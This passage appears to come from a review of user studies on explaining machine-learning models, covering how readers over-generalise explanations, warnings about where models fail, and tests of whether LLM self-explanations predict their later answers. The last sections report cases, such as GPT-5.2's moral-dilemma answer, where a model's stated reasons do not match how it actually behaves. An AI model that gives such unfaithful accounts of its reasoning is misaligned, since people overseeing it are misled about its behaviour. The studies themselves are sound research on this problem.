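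The test had eight questions. In six, participants had to choose the range that contained the model's output, and in the other two, they had to pick which of three requests had the highest or lowest predicted risk. Guessing would give about 1.9 correct answers. Moderated participants averaged 2.85 and crowdworkers 2.66, so people had learned a little. The researchers did not test anyone before showing the explanations, so the scores may partly reflect what people had learned from the predictions alone.

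The drop in ratings after the test results is weak evidence of an illusion, because most people would lower their rating after learning they had scored three out of eight. The drop after the writing task is more convincing because it came before any feedback. It was significant only in the moderated group, who spent about 11 minutes writing, while the crowdworkers spent less than 7. So asking readers to explain a model may correct their overconfidence only if they make a serious attempt.

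Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, which gave the researchers some idea of how people tried to understand the model. They scanned the columns for colour patterns and looked for rules that always held. When they found an exception, they often copied the request into the simulator and changed one fact at a time. All six realised that features interacted but often misjudged how much.

Some participants relied on fragments such as "self-employed in rural areas are high risk" to remember what they had seen, and overlooked the influence of another feature, such as gender. Someone who believes that drinking always matters to the heart-disease model makes the same kind of mistake, remembering the striking fact but not its conditions. Some participants also assumed that a feature's effect always went in one direction, and called the model illogical when it did not.

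A reader with only Mr Bender's text has seen a single case, and more varied examples may help people notice such exceptions. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), a user study of SHAP and LIME, people predicted a model's decisions more accurately after studying a larger number of different cases. Their confidence also depended on the number and variety of cases they had seen.

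### Easy explanations and their gaps

Chromik and colleagues measured how well people understood the model, but not whether they knew which questions an explanation could answer. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this directly with 200 UK crowdworkers in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024). Participants saw predictions of whether someone had a high or low risk of a chronic disease, based on measurements such as BMI and glucose. About half saw predictions from a decision tree, and the rest saw predictions from a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features.

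Each participant saw four types of explanation, each for a different person and disease:

- **Feature importance:** a bar chart of how much the model relied on each feature overall.
- **Decision surface:** a plot of how one person's prediction would change if two of their measurements changed and the rest stayed the same.
- **Counterfactual:** a sentence giving changes to two measurements that would have led to a low-risk prediction.
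- **Model architecture:** the model itself, as a tree diagram or an equation with a table of weights.

Participants judged two statements about each explanation as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". Only one could be judged from the explanation, so the right answer for the other was "cannot infer". For example, participants could work out from the decision surface what would happen if glucose rose to 135, but not whether glucose and BMI were the two most influential of the seven features, because the plot left out the other five.

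| Explanation | Scope | Correct when the explanation settled the statement | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | Local | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | Global | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | Local | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | Global | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures in the last column are estimates from the study's regression coefficients. Random guessing among the three answers would be right 33 per cent of the time. For three of the four explanations, participants recognised what was missing less often than that.

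Xuan and colleagues conclude that the easiest explanations were also the most misleading. Participants found the decision surface and the bar chart easier to understand than the other two explanations, and often read too much into them. But the evidence that easier explanations generally mislead more is limited. The counterfactual was significantly better than the other three at helping people notice what it left unsettled, but the model architecture, which was also hard to understand, had no significant advantage over the two easy explanations. Among individuals, there was no significant relationship between doing well on the statements that the explanations settled and noticing those they didn't.

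Readers were significantly less satisfied with the counterfactual's level of detail than with that of the other explanations, which may explain the counterfactual's advantage. People who feel that something is missing may be slower to assume they have the answer.

Participants were also confident when they should not have been. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence was 72 for statements they could judge from the explanation and 67 for statements they could not. When the explanation gave enough information, participants who were right were more confident than those who were wrong. When it did not, those who correctly chose "cannot infer" were less confident than those who gave a wrong answer, although this difference was significant only for feature importance and model architecture.

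Some participants may have chosen "cannot infer" because they were unsure, not because they had spotted a gap, which would make the correct answers look less confident. On average, participants chose it for 1.9 of eight statements. Together with the accuracy estimates, this implies that they chose it for about 28 per cent of the statements where it was right and 19 per cent of those where it was wrong. The small difference suggests that even the correct answers were often partly due to luck.

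### From the whole model to one case

Readers can also make the opposite mistake and treat a statement about the whole model as the reason for one prediction. Suppose the bank with the toy loan model tells every applicant that "approval depends mainly on how large an applicant's debts are relative to income". Someone with low debts who was rejected for three missed payments may conclude that their debts were the reason. They could then pay off the rest of their debts and be rejected again.

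A reader of Mr Bender's global text might see HDL cholesterol in one of the four rules and think it contributed to his prediction, but the tree did not use it in his case. This mistake would have counted as correct under the answer key in the heart-disease study.

The two global explanations in the study by Xuan and colleagues led to similar errors. The bar chart showed how important each feature was but not whether it raised or lowered the risk. Most participants still accepted or rejected a statement about whether raising BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk. With the decision tree, people tended to assume that the top feature was the most important. In Mr Bender's tree, the top feature is smoking, which settles the prediction for only 15 of the 100 imaginary patients, while cholesterol, the next feature, settles it for 35.

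Participants may have judged the bar-chart statement from general knowledge instead of misreading the chart, since many people already associate a high BMI with diabetes. The statement also concerned the direction of an effect, so it did not test only whether people confuse the whole model with one case. In practice, a patient who reads that BMI is important to a model will have the same background knowledge and may be wrong about the model for the same reason.

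### How far this applies to prose

Almost all of this evidence comes from charts, tables and diagrams. Xuan and colleagues presented each type of explanation in its most common form, and only the counterfactual was in words. People over-read it the least, but 61 per cent of participants still failed to recognise what it left open. It also differed from the others in content, so the result doesn't show that people over-read prose less than charts.

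Some misreadings, such as judging a feature's importance from the slope of a curve, depend on graphics and don't arise in a summary that is only text. Text can be misread in other ways; "alcohol raises the risk", for example, could be about one patient or all of them. A writer can make the scope clear by adding "for Mr Bender", which is harder to do in a bar chart.

The heart-disease texts provide some evidence about prose, because people felt equally sure how the model would treat other patients after reading either kind of text. This fits the illusion of explanatory depth, but the study didn't test whether they were right. Readers of prose probably generalise too far as well, since a missing condition is no easier to notice in a sentence than in a chart. The percentages from the chart studies don't reliably show how often this happens with prose.

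### Stating the limits

Xuan and colleagues doubted that telling readers what a summary does not cover would be enough to prevent wrong inferences. An explanation leaves so many questions open that nobody could list them all, and readers may not know how to apply the limits they read about.

Three of the same researchers, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), later tested the idea in *Explanation Navigator*. They first interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The interviewees usually answered correctly when an explanation contained the information they needed. When it did not, they rarely noticed, and they filled the gap with their own assumptions.

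One explanation consisted of curves showing how a single applicant's score would change if one fact about them changed. All nine interviewees assumed that the curves also applied to other applicants. Another explanation gave SHAP scores, and one person who saw three negative scores concluded that "their values were low and we need to increase them". But a negative score doesn't imply a low value. A high number of late payments would also count against an applicant, and raising it would make things worse.

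Giving people the missing information did not reliably correct these beliefs. When the interviewees later saw three local explanations side by side, they tended to stick with the one they found most intuitive. One person had wrongly judged feature importance from the curves, and when the SHAP scores seemed to match that judgment, took this as proof that it was valid to read the curves that way.

The researchers then ran an online experiment with 316 people, who saw either SHAP scores or curves. One group got only a brief note on what the explanation showed. A second group could also question a chatbot, which told them when the explanation couldn't answer a question and why. For a third group, the chatbot did the same and offered another explanation that could answer the question. Everyone then took a test, without the chatbot, about two new applicants. The table gives the share of unanswerable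 questions for which people correctly chose "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Explanation | Brief note | Chatbot states limits | Chatbot states limits and adds an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Stating the limits helped a lot, but people still missed half or more of the gaps unless they also got an explanation that answered their question. People who had seen SHAP scores also did better on the answerable questions, getting 79.2 per cent correct after the chatbot had stated the limits, compared with 67.6 per cent with the note alone, so the improvement did not come only from answering "cannot tell" more often.

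The exact size of the effect is less certain, because some of the published figures are inconsistent. Four of the ten test questions were answerable and six were not, so the note-only group with SHAP scores should have an overall accuracy of 44.3 per cent, but the paper gives 49.3 per cent.

The chatbot groups also had more practice. They had to ask at least ten questions before the test, and 77.5 per cent of these went beyond what the explanation could answer, so the chatbot repeatedly pointed out the kind of gap that the test was about. These participants spent around 16 minutes on the whole study, compared with 10 for the others. A written warning that people read once would probably have a smaller effect.

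No group received a fixed list of limits, which would be the easiest thing for the writer of a summary to add. The note-only group received a description of what the explanation showed but still missed most of the gaps. A sentence such as "This text explains Mr Bender's prediction" is therefore unlikely on its own to stop readers from generalising.

Stating limits can also make an explanation less attractive. People rated SHAP scores as less detailed when the chatbot only told them about the limits than when they read only the note. The ratings recovered when the chatbot also gave another explanation. An organisation that judges its summaries by reader satisfaction might therefore remove a useful warning.

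Xuan and colleagues based their design on research into how students unlearn misconceptions. That research favours texts that name the mistaken belief, explain why it is wrong and give the correct alternative. A note under Mr Bender's text could follow this pattern:

> The model uses alcohol to make a prediction only for patients who have an unhealthy BMI, are not heavy smokers, and do not have high cholesterol.

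This note is longer than "This explanation applies only to Mr Bender", but readers also learn from it when alcohol does matter. Neither experiment tested a note of this kind. Whoever writes one has to know which mistakes readers are likely to make. They could find out by showing the text to a few people and asking them what the model would predict for someone else.

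## Showing both scopes, or describing groups of cases

A local text can leave readers with false beliefs about the rest of the model, but a global text takes longer to read. Designers have tried two ways to tell readers more about a model without giving them one long text. Some show a local and a global explanation together, or let the reader switch between them. Others describe only a group of cases, often a group on which the model makes many mistakes.

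### Both scopes in a paper recommender

*Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Radensky, Downey and colleagues, 2021) studied Semantic Sanity, a system that recommends computer-science papers. The system gives a weight to each of 15,000 terms, such as "fake news", and uses the weights to choose papers for a user's feed. The explanations were lists of terms, not sentences. The global list showed the 80 terms most closely related to the feed, and a local list showed two to four terms that helped explain why the system recommended a particular paper.

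In the first of two 30-person studies, computer-science researchers had up to 15 minutes to improve a feed on a topic of their choice. Fifteen people tried the local and global explanations in turn, and the other 15 had both at once. People with both agreed more strongly that they could explain how the system should change when the feed was not completely relevant (p = 0.015 compared with global only, and 0.030 compared with local only). Neither difference remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The question measured only perceived understanding, and nobody checked whether participants' ideas would have improved the feed.

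The second study used two ready-made feeds, so the researchers could score some answers. Participants judged whether six recommended papers were relevant to the feed's topic. They then ranked three new papers in the order they expected from the system, which is a small forward simulation test. Neither task showed significant differences between local, global and combined explanations, and the advantage in the ratings did not reappear. The ranking task was unlikely to detect a difference because it tested whether people put one particular paper last, and a third of them would have done so by guessing.

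On one feed, people with both explanations took longer to judge the papers than people with either one alone. They also took longer to rank the new papers than people with only the global list. This may be because they had more to read. But the analysis was unplanned and involved only 22 people, and the p-values were again uncorrected. The other feed showed no such pattern, and a follow-up with time limits did not support the findings.

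The global list also made the fault easier to notice in one feed than in the other. In a feed on misinformation on social media, the system had focused too narrowly on the coronavirus, and readers could see "covid" among the top terms. In a feed on educational technology for diverse users, the system ranked papers on gender diversity too low because its top terms for diversity were about ethnicity. Readers could notice this from the list only if they thought of the terms that were missing.

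People given both local and global explanations may neglect one of them. In the first study, people who had only local explanations opened one 9.3 times on average, while those who also had the global list did so 2.7 times. The screen layout, which the researchers changed for the second study, may explain part of this difference. Nine of the 30 participants in the first study said they forgot the local explanations or rarely used them, and only one said they had not used the global list.

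### Predicting an image classifier

In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) found a clearer benefit from adding local explanations to a global one. They asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether an image classifier would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". Everyone got basic facts about the classifier, including its accuracy and three example predictions.

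One group got nothing else. Another saw a global chart of how much six concepts, such as "striped" and "horse shape", generally contributed to the zebra label. The last group saw this chart and, for each picture, a local chart scoring the same six concepts. The table shows the share of the classifier's outputs that people predicted correctly. A picture is "unclear" if fewer than 80 per cent of participants agreed on whether the label should be "zebra".

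| Pictures | No explanation | Global | Global and local |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 69% | 65% | 82% |
| Classifier right (19) | 66% | 66% | 84% |
| Classifier wrong (11) | 68% | 68% | 74% |
| Unclear (10) | 65% | 58% | 72% |

The figures are not entirely consistent, because the group without explanations scored 69 per cent overall, which is higher than its score on any of the three kinds of picture. Weighting the scores for each kind by its number of pictures gives 66 per cent for this group and 78 per cent for the group with both charts. The gain from having both charts is about the same either way, at 12 or 13 percentage points.

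This gain doesn't show that people needed both scopes, because no group saw only the local charts. Some participants said they gave more weight to a local score if the concept was important in the global chart, but the global chart alone did not help. Schrouff and colleagues point out that the task was about single pictures, many of them unusual, so it may not have tested global explanations well.

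The local charts may also have revealed some of the answers. Each chart came from the classifier's response to the picture people were about to predict, so a high score for "striped" was a strong hint that the label was "zebra". Some participants wondered whether scores of zero meant that the label wasn't "zebra". People might have gained much less if they had studied local charts for other pictures and then predicted new ones without help. The improvement was also smallest, and not significant, on the pictures that the classifier got wrong, where a user most needs to anticipate its output.

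### Moving between scopes on request

Chromik's *Making SHAP Rap* describes a prototype called SHAPRap that keeps the screen short by showing text only when the user asks for it. A table of loan requests has cells coloured red or green according to whether a fact raised or lowered the predicted risk of default. Charts next to the table show how each value has contributed to other predictions. Users can hover over a cell or chart to read a text explanation.

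People tend to read too much into a local explanation. To warn them not to generalise from an unusual case, an orange circle marks any contribution that is very unusual for the value in question.

Sixteen people explored the prototype for 10 to 15 minutes, then used the global charts to predict the model's output for six loan requests. Six participants did worse than random guessing. Eleven thought they understood at least which features mattered more than others, but only six of those eleven did better than random guessing. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether switching between scopes helped.

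Several participants liked the written explanations, and one found the graph "quite difficult to understand on its own". Another suggested adding an executive summary for each loan request and for the global view. With explanations of only single cells and charts, readers have to work out the overall picture themselves.

### Describing part of a model

A subgroup summary can be short and still cover many cases. An example for the heart-disease tree is "Heavy smokers and patients with high cholesterol get a high-risk prediction", which gives the output for 50 of the 100 imaginary patients. A reader who guesses high or low risk with equal chance for the other 50 will be right for 75 patients on average, and one who assumes the other 50 are all low-risk will be right for 89.

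The subgroup summary does well because two simple facts account for 50 of the 61 high-risk predictions. By comparison, Mr Bender's local text, which has four conditions, led to only 44 to 61 correct predictions, and the shortened global text needs six conditions to determine the prediction in all 100 cases.

For some models, describing a group defined by one feature would not help anyone predict the output. One is the earlier example of a model that predicts a high risk only for patients with both an unhealthy BMI and heavy drinking, or with neither.

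Most experiments with group descriptions have tested statements about how often the model is right. These statements don't describe what the model will output, but they can help people decide when to rely on it.

### Warnings about where a model fails

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, call such statements behaviour descriptions. One example from their experiment is "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". They recommend simple descriptions that people can act on, limited to common or serious problems.

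The study recruited 225 crowdworkers and excluded 16, most for failing an attention check. Participants either judged whether hotel reviews were fake or sorted satellite images or photographs of birds into ten classes. For each task, some worked alone, some saw an AI system's answers, and some saw both the answers and descriptions of the system's behaviour.

The researchers prepared the AI's answers in advance, rather than using a real model, so that everyone would see the same number of mistakes. Each person worked through 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, 2 of the 5 cases in one group where it was weak, and 1 of the 5 in another.

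| Task | Group with 40% accuracy | Group with 20% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Fewer than 50 words | More than three exclamation marks |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
| Birds | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

People who had the AI and the descriptions were more accurate than people working alone, by 6 to 22 percentage points on the reviews and 0 to 16 points on the birds (95 per cent confidence intervals). Accuracy did not differ significantly on the satellite images, where people were already about 90 per cent accurate without help.

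These comparisons combine the effect of the AI with that of the descriptions. Comparing the two groups that had the AI isolates the effect of the descriptions, and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly on any task. The best evidence for the descriptions is that, on the woodpeckers, people who saw only the AI's answers often accepted its mistakes and did significantly worse than both people who also saw descriptions and people working alone.

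Participants left much of the available information unused when judging the reviews. With only two possible answers, a model that is right 20 per cent of the time is very informative, because the opposite answer is right 80 per cent of the time. If participants had reversed the AI's answer in both weak groups and accepted it everywhere else, they would have judged 26 of the 30 reviews correctly, or 87 per cent. Accepting every answer would have given them 73 per cent, and even the people with descriptions averaged less than that.

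Cabrera and colleagues think the warnings about reviews did not help people decide whether to override the AI. A reader warned that the model confuses two woodpeckers knows what to look for, but someone who can't recognise a fake review has no obvious next step. The instruction "choose the opposite answer" might have worked better, though nobody tested it.

Participants also didn't have to recognise the weak groups or remember the warnings, because each warning appeared on the screen with the cases it applied to. A person who reads a summary in advance has to do both. Broader descriptions may be easier to remember. One participant who saw no descriptions noticed that the AI was good at "the main class of birds" but could get the subclass wrong, a single description that covers both the wrens and the woodpeckers.

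### Rules learned from people's mistakes

Cabrera and colleagues chose the weak groups themselves. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, wrote a program called IntegrAI that looks for groups automatically and describes them in words. It works in five steps:

1. Collect people's answers with and without the AI's help, to learn when they already rely on it.
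2. Convert each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases have similar lists.
3. Search for a region, meaning a set of similar cases, where one instruction ("use the AI's answer" or "ignore it") would improve people's answers most.
4. Give a language model 15 examples from the region and five from outside, and ask it for a short description.
5. Find the outside example that fits the description best and the inside example that fits it worst, add both to the list of examples, and ask for a new description. Repeat this several times.

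The third step calculates a gain for each possible region:

gain = sum over the region's cases of (loss with people's usual habits − loss when they follow the instruction)

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the gain is the number of mistakes the instruction prevents minus the number it causes. The program also limits the size of a region and requires most of the cases in it to call for the same instruction.

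The fifth step makes the description more specific. For photographs of empty highways at night, the first description included only the highway, the night and the weather, because the captions never mentioned that there were no cars. The counterexamples included a busy city street, and the final description specified an uncongested highway.

Participants then had a lesson on each region. They answered one case and found out whether they and the AI had been right. Next, they saw the description, the instruction, how accurate people and the AI were in that region, and a gallery of examples.

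The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with the help of GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI language model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
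| People with the AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| The same, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| The same, with rules on the screen but no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| The same, with lessons and rules on the screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons improved accuracy on the traffic lights by 5.4 points, which was significant after correction (p = 0.042). They made no difference on the exam questions. Showing the rules during the task did not significantly help in either case.

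The written descriptions probably did not cause the improvement. Most of the ten descriptions for the traffic-light task were nearly interchangeable. For example, two were about city streets and highways, one with typical traffic and no severe weather, and the other with varying weather, traffic and signs. Nobody could use these to decide which instruction applied to a photograph. Participants may have learned more from the feedback and the example pictures.

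Another group had lessons with feedback but no descriptions, based on regions that a different program had found. They scored 80.4 per cent. Mozannar and colleagues note that this was not significantly better than having no lessons, but it was not clearly worse than their own method either, since the difference was 2.2 points with a standard error of about 1.9.

The descriptions for the exam questions were much clearer, for example "Questions related to psychology and neuroscience", but those lessons didn't help. The researchers suggest two reasons. The AI was about 20 points more accurate than people working alone, so there were probably few subjects where ignoring it would help. The AI also gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer, and these explanations sometimes expressed doubt, which already warned people to be careful.

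Everyone in the traffic-light study, including people without lessons, also saw a card that gave the AI's accuracy for several groups of photographs. The AI was 62 per cent accurate on photographs with one to four traffic lights and 86 per cent accurate on those with none. But someone who can't tell whether a blurred photograph contains a traffic light won't know which figure applies.

People could see the AI's answer, so the card would have been more useful if it had sorted the pictures by that answer. About half of the pictures contained a traffic light, and the card gave the AI's overall accuracy as 78 per cent. These figures imply that the AI was right about 83 per cent of the time when it reported a traffic light and 74 per cent of the time when it did not. A usable summary would therefore be "Check more carefully when the AI finds no traffic light".

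In an earlier experiment that Mozannar and colleagues cite, participants wrote their own descriptions of where an AI was weak. Only half described those weaknesses accurately, and that half performed better. This is a reason to give readers a description instead of having them infer one from examples, although the successful participants may just have been more attentive.

### When a group description is worth giving

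A warning about a group is most useful if the group contains a large share of the model's mistakes and the model is often wrong within it. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) checked whether such groups exist for language models. They sorted exam questions by subject and school maths problems by the skill required, then looked for groups in which at least a third of the answers were wrong.

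| Model and questions | Groups found | Share of all mistakes in these groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, exam questions in maths | 5 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, exam questions in health | 2 | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, school maths | 5 | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o, school maths | 1 | 11.2% |

A lack of weak groups therefore does not explain why the lessons on exam questions failed. For GPT-3.5-turbo, one sentence telling people to check its answers to maths exam questions would have covered every mistake in that category. The newer GPT-4o's mistakes in school maths were more scattered, so a warning about one skill would miss almost nine in ten of them. Listing more skills would cover more mistakes, but readers would have more to remember, and the model usually gets problems that test those skills right.

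Finding the groups automatically is also difficult. Stringham and colleagues tested whether programs could recover weak groups that the researchers already knew about. A method that prompted a language model to describe the failures came close, but IntegrAI did not.

They also argue that the accuracy of people's final answers is a poor measure of these lessons. Someone may know that a model is bad at algebra and still be unable to solve an equation. In their user study, teaching helped people anticipate the model's mistakes, even though it had not improved final answers on the same task in earlier work.

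A simple formula shows how these conditions combine. Suppose that a reader normally accepts the model's output, but makes their own decision whenever they recognise a case from the group in the warning. Then

change in correct decisions = n × r × (h − m)

where n is the number of cases in the group, r is the share of them that the reader recognises, h is the reader's own accuracy on those cases and m is the model's accuracy on them.

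For example, a bank's model might make 100 mistakes on 1,000 loan applications. In the first three rows of the table, 60 of those mistakes involve the 120 self-employed applicants. In the last row, mistakes are equally common in every group.

| Situation | n | r | h | m | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer recognises every case | 120 | 100% | 80% | 50% | +36 |
| Loan officer recognises half the cases | 120 | 50% | 80% | 50% | +18 |
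| Loan officer is no better than the model | 120 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Mistakes are evenly spread | 120 | 100% | 80% | 90% | −12 |

Loan officers can easily apply a warning about self-employed applicants, because employment status is on the application form. If the warning were about "applicants with an unstable income", they would probably miss some cases and disagree about others. In the last row, the warning does harm because officers override a model that is more accurate than they are.

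The formula overstates the benefit if readers would have noticed the mistakes anyway. Cabrera and colleagues think this happened with the satellite images, where people corrected the AI's mistakes about glaciers and golf courses without being warned.

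## Summaries of what a language model does

Most of the models described so far take a fixed list of facts and return one of a few outputs. A large language model (LLM), the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes any text and writes text in reply.

A summary of the toy loan model can name all three of its features, but a chatbot's reply may depend on any word in the request, the order of the words, or something the user wrote an hour earlier. Nobody can list all the possible requests, so no summary can cover them all, and a rule's coverage has no definite value until someone decides which requests to count.

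Fidelity is also harder to measure. Two replies can differ in wording and mean the same thing, so researchers must decide when a reader's prediction counts as right. The experiments below mostly avoid this problem by using questions with yes-or-no or very short answers. A model can also give different replies to the same request. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on LLMs' explanations of their own answers, points out that these explanations vary between runs too.

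Such a self-explanation is the most common local summary of an LLM, and the user only has to ask for it. But it is more output from the same model, and nothing ensures that it matches whatever produced the answer. The program that described Mr Bender's prediction, by contrast, copied its conditions from the decision tree. Asking an LLM for an explanation can also affect its answer, and *From Plausible to Actionable* cites experiments in which doing so made models less accurate.

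*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) tested explanations that can be checked by querying the model again. For example, if a model claims that a certain edit would change its answer, a researcher can make the edit and see whether the answer changes. How faithful the explanations were depended on the model and the dataset. This check doesn't work for a free-form paragraph of reasons, so researchers use counterfactual simulation instead, in which someone uses the explanation to predict the model's answer to a changed question.

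### One test, step by step

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, give an example with OpenAI's GPT-5.2:

1. The researchers present a moral dilemma. If a vehicle continues straight, four men will die, and if it swerves, four women will die.
2. GPT-5.2 chooses to continue straight. It explains that the numbers are equal, so it follows the principle of not taking active measures.
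3. The researchers swap the men and the women.
4. A predictor, which may be a person or another LLM, guesses GPT-5.2's new answer. It guesses once knowing only the first question and answer, and once with the explanation as well.
5. GPT-5.2 answers the changed question, and the researchers compare its answer with the guesses.

Anyone who believed the explanation would expect GPT-5.2 to continue straight again. Instead, it swerved, killing the four men. GPT-5.2 spared the women both times, although a single pair of questions can't prove that gender was the reason.

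One such pair says little about explanations in general, so the researchers average over many. The gain is the predictors' accuracy with explanations minus their accuracy without them. Mayne and colleagues also divide it by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them, they gain 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, a normalised gain of 30 per cent.

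The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions. Apart from moral dilemmas, the questions asked for yes-or-no predictions about people described by a few facts, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will resign. The changed question usually described another real person from the same data who differed in one or two of those facts. Five LLMs acted as predictors.

Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11 to 37 per cent of the possible gain. But about 5 to 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer, as in the GPT-5.2 example.

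Random variation in the models' answers explains only part of the remaining error. For Qwen3-32B, the normalised gain was 36 per cent, whereas a predictor given the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached 78 per cent.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model knows something special about itself by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, which they take as evidence of self-knowledge. But the substitutes kept between 88 and 95 per cent of the gain, so most of the benefit came from plausible reasons that another model could also supply.

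These results are encouraging for questions like the loan model's, which have a short list of facts and two possible outputs. The benefit was smallest for the moral dilemmas, where the normalised gain averaged 6 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for predicting diabetes. Mayne and colleagues describe extending the work to free-text answers as an open problem. The study did not use human predictors.

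### What people gained from self-explanations

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested both people and automated judges, which are LLMs that stand in for the reader. All the questions were yes-or-no and required general knowledge and a little reasoning.

The 28 volunteers were students, most of whom used LLMs frequently. They saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, then predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

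One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 answered no, because Oscars have a different purpose, size and weight, and the game would damage them. The follow-up question was whether they could replace the pins if someone modified them to have the right size, shape and weight.

The change removes some of GPT-4's reasons and leaves others, and the reader can't tell from the explanation whether the remaining ones would be enough for another "no". Mr Bender's local text had the same gap, since it listed four conditions without showing that two were sufficient.

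Explanations raised people's overall accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. The table shows the results for different kinds of follow-up.

| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Reverses a condition with "if" | 36% | 40% |
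| Written freely by an LLM (average of three models) | 53% | 53% |

Each phase had 100 predictions per kind of follow-up, and the last row covers three kinds, so the overall gain is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Hong and Roth therefore overstate the result for people when they write that explanations consistently improved accuracy for both people and automated judges.

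Participants became much more confident that they could predict GPT-4, with average confidence rising from 3.21 to 4.38, but their predictions hardly improved. They were overconfident, much like the people who read too much into charts of feature importance. Some explanations even misled them. One participant predicted that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous because GPT-4's explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs. Hong and Roth use this as an example of a persuasive detail that didn't determine the model's next answer.

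Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up, but helped little when the follow-up changed a condition they had not addressed. People did worse than chance on the "if" questions. The study's instructions may have contributed, because they gave "opposite conditions, opposite answer" as a typical way to reason.

### What automated judges gained

The automated judges seemed to benefit much more than people did. For GPT-4's explanations, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, the stronger judge, rose by about 17 points on average across the kinds of explanation and follow-up.

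But the judges could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted that as a wrong answer. GPT-4.1 declined much less often when it had an explanation, so its score would have risen even if its guesses had been no better. People had to guess every time. If a coin toss replaced each missing guess, GPT-4.1's average gain would fall from 17 points to about 9.

That is still more than people gained, though the exact size of the gain is uncertain. For one combination, the published table reports that GPT-4.1 guessed on 52.8 per cent of questions and answered 56.1 per cent correctly, which is impossible under the scoring rule.

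An automated judge is also a poor substitute for a particular human reader. On the questions that people had answered, the judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

### Self-explanations and attributions in words

A program can also explain an LLM's answer by changing parts of the input and measuring which changes affect the answer most. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth turned these measurements, called feature attributions, into sentences and compared them with the models' explanations of their own answers. They used three small models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, to answer questions about Wikipedia passages.

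One question was who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805. The answer was Arthur Woolf. The explanations came in six forms:

- **Sentence:** a fixed template, "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the highest-scoring sentence from the passage.
- **Word:** a similar template with only the highest-scoring word, "Arthur".
- **Sentence and word:** both of these together.
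- **Rewritten attribution:** a more fluent version of the attribution, written by another LLM.
- **Justification:** an explanation that the model wrote after giving its answer.
- **Step-by-step reasoning:** the reasoning that the model wrote before giving its answer.

GPT-5-mini served as the judge and predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage. There were 1,204 pairs of questions. The table gives the change in the percentage of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

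| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Sentence and word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Justification | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Rewritten attribution | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

The model's reasoning before its answer helped most, but the sentence an outside program selected helped more than the model's own justification, so neither source of explanation was consistently better. The rewritten attributions were more fluent than the clumsy template but did far worse.

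The judge may have gained much of this by learning about the passage rather than the model. The paper's main text describes a judge that can see the passage, but the prompts in its appendix include only the questions, the first answer and the explanation. If the researchers used those prompts, an explanation that quotes the passage gives the judge facts that the model already had.

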